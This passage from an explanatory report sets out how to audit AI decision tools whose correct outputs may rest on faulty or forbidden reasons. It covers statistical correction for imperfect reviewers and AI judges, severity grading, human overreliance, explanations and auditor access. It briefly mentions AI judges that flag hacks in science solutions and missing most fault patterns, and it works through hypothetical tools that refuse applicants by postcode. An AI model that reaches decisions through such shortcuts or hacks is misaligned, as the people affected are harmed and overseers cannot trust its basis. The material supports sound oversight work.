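These extra cases distort the overall share of flagged decisions unless the auditor weights the results. Suppose 700 of 9,700 correct decisions have high stakes and 9,000 are routine, and reviewers examine 150 of each. They flag 21 of the high-stakes decisions (14%) and 9 of the routine ones (6%). That is 30 out of 300, or 10%, but high-stakes decisions make up half of the sample and only 7% of all correct decisions. The weighted share is (700 × 14% + 9,000 × 6%) / 9,700, or 6.6%.

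### Correcting for the reviewers' mistakes

In a simpler case with no extra sampling, a tool has made 10,000 decisions, of which 300 are wrong. The auditor randomly samples 300 of the 9,700 correct decisions, and reviewers flag 30 of those (10%) as having a faulty basis.

The true share is probably not 10%, because reviewers miss some faulty decisions and flag some sound ones. A reviewer's *sensitivity* is the share of faulty cases that the reviewer, whether a person, an AI judge or a panel, flags. Its *specificity* is the share of sound cases it clears. This example uses an assumed sensitivity of 60%, close to the 61% measured for the panel of AI judges that looked for hacks in science problems, and an assumed specificity of 98%.

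Let *p* be the share of decisions flagged, *π* the true faulty share, *a* the sensitivity and *b* the specificity. Some flags are on faulty decisions and the rest are false alarms on sound ones, so

*p* = *aπ* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *π*).

Collecting the terms with *π* gives *p* = *π*(*a* + *b* − 1) + (1 − *b*), and therefore

*π* = (*p* + *b* − 1) / (*a* + *b* − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review how to use it. For the example it gives

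*π* = (0.10 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.58 = 13.8%,

or about 1,340 of the 9,700 correct decisions. In the sample, this means that about 41 decisions had a faulty basis. The reviewers caught 25 of them, missed 16 or 17, and raised about five false alarms. The tool is 97% accurate, but it decided only about 84% of all cases correctly on a sound basis.

Another random sample of 300 would have produced a somewhat different number of flags. If the detector's two rates are known exactly, the standard error of the estimate is

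√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) / (*a* + *b* − 1) = 0.0173 / 0.58 = 3.0 percentage points.

The 95% range is therefore roughly 8 to 20%, or between 770 and 1,900 decisions.

### When the detector's rates are uncertain

In practice nobody knows the two rates exactly, and the estimate is sensitive to both. This table keeps the flag rate at 10% and changes one of the two rates at a time.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated faulty share |
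|---|---|---|
| 60% | 98% | 13.8% |
| 40% | 98% | 21.1% |
| 80% | 98% | 10.3% |
| 60% | 100% | 16.7% |
| 60% | 95% | 9.1% |
| 60% | 90% | 0% |

If reviewers wrongly flag 10% of sound decisions, false alarms alone could account for all 30 flags. The panel of AI judges wrongly flagged 17% of sound solutions. With the panel's error rates, the formula would give a faulty share of −16%, which is impossible, so those rates cannot apply to this sample. The correction also becomes unstable as *a* + *b* approaches 1, because the detector is then little better than chance and the formula divides by a number close to zero.

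An auditor can measure the rates by giving the reviewers cases with known answers. Suppose they catch 30 of 50 faulty cases and clear 98 of 100 sound ones. The best estimate is still 13.8%, but the uncertainty in the two rates widens the range to about 6 to 22%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) suggests starting with a small pilot, such as ten cases of each kind, and using it to decide how many more of each to label. In this example the most efficient mix is about 1.8 sound cases for every faulty one.

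Too few known cases can make the correction useless. Edwards and colleagues estimated how common HIV was among pregnant women in an East African survey. A rapid test was positive for 12 of 225, or 5.3%, and the correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%. But the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly because the study that measured the test's specificity included only 32 uninfected people. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports a similar problem in comparing AI systems under two conditions. With 48 labeled cases for each condition, the corrected difference could have been anywhere from −15 to +20 percentage points.

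The calculation also assumes that the detector performs as well on the real sample as on the known cases. Planted faults may be easier to notice than natural ones. If reviewers catch 60% of planted faults but only 40% of natural ones, the true faulty share is 21%, and auditors could not tell this from the flag count.

The range will also be too narrow if related cases are treated as independent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this correction to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper raise similar points. It calculated the range by repeatedly resampling whole papers, because pairs of comments on the same paper resemble each other. An auditor with several claims from one household should likewise resample whole households.

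A detector that flags nothing gives little reassurance if nobody has measured its sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that reported no faults in one batch of customer transactions, but it recognized only about a fifth of the known fault patterns.

### Grading severity

The estimate of 1,340 decisions treats a trivial slip and a dangerous shortcut alike, so the auditor also needs to grade what the reviewers found. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, did this for 100 debt-collection cases that a California court had already decided. In each, the court had granted a default judgment, which a creditor can win when the person it is suing does not respond. The researchers sorted the defects by what the court should have done:

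- **Amend.** In 37 cases, the creditor should have corrected its papers first.
- **Reduce.** In four cases, the court should have awarded less money.
- **Reject.** In four cases, the court should not have granted judgment at all, for instance because the claim was too old.

Many of the 37 creditors might have won anyway after correcting their papers. A single count of defective cases would have treated an unproven address the same as a claim that was too old.

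Since the decisions under review were all correct, auditors have to grade an AI system on what the same reasons could lead to in other cases.

| Grade | Finding | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | The decision did not depend on the flaw | A slip in a side calculation | Record it |
| Serious | The same method would give wrong decisions in realistic cases | The tool refuses an applicant by postcode, and her income is also too high | Restrict the system, fix it and test it again |
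| Critical | The ground is forbidden, or the fault could kill or seriously injure someone | The car stops for a shadow and has not detected the pedestrian | Stop the affected use at once |

Whether a past decision can legally stand is a separate question. It depends on whether a sound process would necessarily have reached the same result.

An operator can restrict a system rather than withdraw it if the affected cases can be recognized in advance. If the benefits tool misreads only the incomes of self-employed people, the office can send their claims to caseworkers and keep using the tool for everyone else. If the tool decides every claim by postcode, the office should withdraw it, because no group of claims is safe. Testing a fix requires a fresh sample and new test cases, because the developers may have tuned the system to the old ones.

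### The person who signs

In decision support, a person can correct the tool's mistakes, so an auditor might prefer to measure the joint error rate of the person and the tool. Radpour (2026) argues for measuring safety this way in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*. If a person notices 80% of hazards, an AI system notices 70%, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 6% of hazards (0.2 × 0.3). But if the person defers to the system, both will miss 30%. Radpour calls such correlated errors the most dangerous case.

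The joint error rate, like the tool's own, still misses correct decisions made for faulty reasons. Suppose caseworkers catch 200 of the benefits tool's 300 mistakes and add none of their own. The joint error rate falls from 3% to 1%, but it would be 1% whether or not they had noticed anything wrong with the other 1,340 decisions. Research on human reliance has the same limit. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition in which "appropriate reliance" means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. By that definition, a caseworker who accepts a correct refusal without reading it has relied on the tool appropriately.

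People have little reason to check advice they already agree with, and finding a flaw may not change their minds. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites research in which an AI system gave a correct decision with a flawed explanation. Most participants tried to reconcile the two rather than immediately doubt the decision.

Experience may not correct this. In the four experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted their reliance on an adviser only if they learned the right answers as they went along. Without that feedback, an AI model that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. But even feedback could mislead a caseworker if she learns only whether each decision was right, because every refusal that is right by luck gives her another reason to trust the tool.

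A caseworker's own check can give the final decision a sound basis, so the auditor needs to know what she checked before signing. One way to find out is to have her record her finding on each condition before she sees the advice.

### Do explanations help?

Most experiments on explanations test whether people reject wrong advice. Kaufman and Kirsh (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, came closer to testing right decisions with wrong reasons. They showed 232 people simulated drives in which the car always drove the same way but its explanations were sometimes wrong. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) reports that average confidence in the car's driving was 5.16 with accurate explanations, 3.68 in the low-error condition and 2.84 in the high-error condition.

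People can judge a good result less favorably when the car gives a bad reason for it, at least if they can see the road and compare it with the car's explanation. That judgment may be mistaken. A driving model's explanation often has little effect on its path, so a false explanation can make people distrust a car that braked for a good reason.

When people cannot easily check advice themselves, explanations tend to make them more likely to follow it without making them better at telling correct advice from incorrect. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. But there was no significant difference between the effect on correct advice and the effect on incorrect advice, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart. In an eye-tracking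 study, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people spent more time looking at the area with the explanations but accepted about as much advice as before.

Explanations work better when they make the answer quicker to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022), people solved mazes with an AI system that sometimes gave the wrong exit. When the system also highlighted its path, people followed fewer wrong answers on the hard mazes, where tracing the path presumably took much less effort than solving the maze.

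#### A study with law students

Worledge and colleagues applied this idea to default judgments. Their assistant checks seven legal requirements separately and links each recommendation to a passage in the case file. They trained 66 law students and gave each 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Half the reviews came from students who had the assistant.

Students with the assistant judged 4.9 percentage points more of the requirements correctly and took 26% less time. The largest gains came where the answer was scattered through a long file. Accuracy rose from 78% to 88% on whether the creditor had proved the date of the last payment and sued in time. This was slightly better than the assistant's own 86%, so the students did not simply copy it. Accuracy stayed at 90% on whether the request matched the original complaint, although the assistant alone scored 93%.

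The researchers did not test whether students would notice a correct recommendation with an irrelevant citation. Students also saw the recommendation and the explanation together, so either could have produced the gain. When time ran out, the website marked any unanswered requirement as satisfied, which may have penalized the slower group. The checklist is still a useful design for an audit, because a reviewer who has to decide each condition separately is less likely to skip one.

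Studies of working judges provide less evidence about reasons. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to training with or without an AI assistant. They estimate that access to the assistant, combined with specific training, raised the number of cases resolved by 6.3% in a district with typical exposure. Appeals fell slightly and writing quality rose slightly, but neither measure shows whether the judges had good grounds for their decisions. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on algorithms that predict reoffending and find at most modest effects on judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions.

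#### A study of driver assistance

In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) studied drivers supervising a car that steers and brakes for itself. In a simulator, 48 drivers each faced six hazards that the car failed to handle, and no alarm alerted them. Some drivers saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, some saw its planned path, some saw both and some saw neither. When the car failed, the hazard had no box or the planned path ran into it.

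The boxes raised drivers' awareness of the situation by 0.61 points on a questionnaire with a top score of 7. The planned path raised their trust by about 16 points, with scores ranging from 0 to 91, even though they rated it after the car had failed. Neither display had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over in time, which they did in about 86% of cases. With only 12 drivers per display, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Further analysis suggested that the displays may help indirectly, by making drivers more aware.

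All of these failures would have ended in a collision if the driver had done nothing. But the same display could also reveal when the car is right to stop but does so for the wrong reason. If the car braked for a shadow just as a pedestrian stepped out, the driver would see a box around the shadow and none around the pedestrian.

### Warnings that advice is unreliable

A tool can also warn its user when there is a specific reason to doubt its advice. *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2022) proposes building such warnings, which it calls *defeaters*, into decision-support systems. A *rebutting defeater* is evidence that the advice is wrong, such as a payslip showing that the applicant earns £15,000. An *undercutting defeater* is evidence that the advice should carry less weight, such as a notice that the tool relied mainly on the postcode.

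They cite a way to measure the loss of support. If *E* is the tool's advice to refuse and *H* is the claim that the applicant is ineligible, the support that *E* gives *H* is

log [P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*)].

Suppose the tool advises refusal for 90% of ineligible applicants and 5% of eligible ones. Advice to refuse is 18 times as likely for an ineligible applicant as for an eligible one, so it is strong evidence of ineligibility. The caseworker now learns that in this applicant's postcode the tool advises refusal for 90% of both groups. The ratio falls to 1, so the advice gives her no evidence about eligibility. The applicant may still be ineligible, so this kind of warning is also useful when the decision is correct.

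Their main case is a system that the Dutch tax agency used to check benefit claims. In 2013 the agency added an algorithm that flagged applications as potentially fraudulent, and wrongly flagged many people with dual nationality. An official formally decided whether to investigate, but management deliberately told officials only whether the system had flagged an application, not why, and they had no other source to check. In 2020 the Dutch data-protection authority found the use of dual nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The affair played an important part in the government's resignation in 2021.

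Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest what the officials could have seen:

- a list of the features that counted most toward the label
- a notice that the application was unlike those the algorithm had learned from
- evidence of honesty, such as several years of tax payments from the stated address
- a notice that fraudsters had changed their methods since the training data was collected
- a warning if the label would change with the applicant's nationality

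They class the nationality warning as a rebutting defeater. It seems closer to an undercutting defeater, because it shows that the label has a faulty basis, not that the applicant is honest. They accept that bias does not always make an output wrong, but think that biased systems are generally less accurate. The warning is useful for an audit of correct decisions under either classification, because it would also appear for a dual national who had committed fraud.

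Buijsman and Veluwenkamp acknowledge that defeaters have drawbacks. Officials need more time, may struggle to weigh conflicting evidence, and may have no clear answer if every warning undercuts the advice and nothing replaces it.

In the five studies of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgment, even though the advice was usually wrong. A warning may therefore fail when the right response to it is "I don't know", unless the case also goes to someone who can find out.

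Warnings may also work only for some tasks. Scientific American describes a Boston University study in which researchers told students that ChatGPT often summarizes academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex math. The students checked its summaries significantly more often, but the warning had no significant effect on how often they checked its math.

### What access an auditor needs

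Each part of the audit needs a different kind of access. An outside auditor who sees only examples chosen by the company cannot estimate what share of the correct decisions were made for faulty reasons.

| What the auditor wants to know | Access needed |
|---|---|
| How many correct decisions have a faulty basis | The full list of decisions, from which the auditor draws the sample |
| Whether a suspected shortcut changes decisions | Permission to run edited cases through the exact version in use |
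| Whether the written reasons affect the decision | The ability to edit those reasons and let the system continue |
| Whether a forbidden ground enters the calculation without changing any result | The model's code and internals |
| Whether the person who signed had checked the advice | Case logs and interviews with staff |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends similarly deep access for audits of the leading AI companies, including model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews. To protect trade secrets, a few auditors could see the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The lowest of the four proposed levels of assurance matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At the highest, which is not yet feasible, auditors could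 rule out significant deception.

Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when the facts behind them change. A faulty share of 13.8% applies to one version of a tool and one period's claims, so an office that updates the tool needs a new estimate.

### What the standards ask about

Brundage and colleagues say that standards for how companies work with outside assessors are still at an early stage, and that developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. Of the four kinds of risk in their proposal, unintended behavior is the closest to faulty reasons, because it includes errors made when a system pursues the wrong goal.

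Rules for users tend to focus on errors. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, examined all the AI rules and guidelines of the New York court system. The rules tell legal aid programs to track their own error rates, and they leave judges to improvise tests. A program that followed this instruction would count the 300 wrong decisions in the worked example but could ignore the 9,700 correct ones.

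Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead makes human oversight a central safeguard for high-risk systems. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, connect oversight with a philosophical account of "meaningful human control". Under this account, a system must *track* the relevant human reasons, meaning that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. An auditor could check this with a counterfactual test, but the account is a theory of control and doesn't define a passing result.

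### What an audit costs

The default-judgment audit gives a rough idea of the labor involved. Three law students checked each case file of about 55 pages, taking an average of 14 minutes each, or 42 minutes per case. At that rate, reviewing 300 sampled decisions would take 210 hours. Reviewing 150 known cases as well, to measure the reviewers' error rates, would take another 105 hours. At an assumed £60 an hour, the total cost would be £18,900, not counting the reruns, the negotiations over access or the report. Finding out what a decision was based on may also take longer than checking a file against a list. Halving the width of the range would require about four times as many cases.

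An AI judge could reduce the hours, but most of the uncertainty would remain. If one with the same 60% and 98% rates graded all 9,700 correct decisions, the range would narrow only from 6–22% to about 8–19%, because the rest of the uncertainty comes from the 150 known cases. Experts who made no mistakes could get almost the same range by grading 150 random decisions without a detector. Lee and colleagues work out when an AI judge improves on human grading alone, which depends on its two rates and the true share. A detector as weak as this one is more useful for finding suspicious decisions for experts to examine than for estimating that share.
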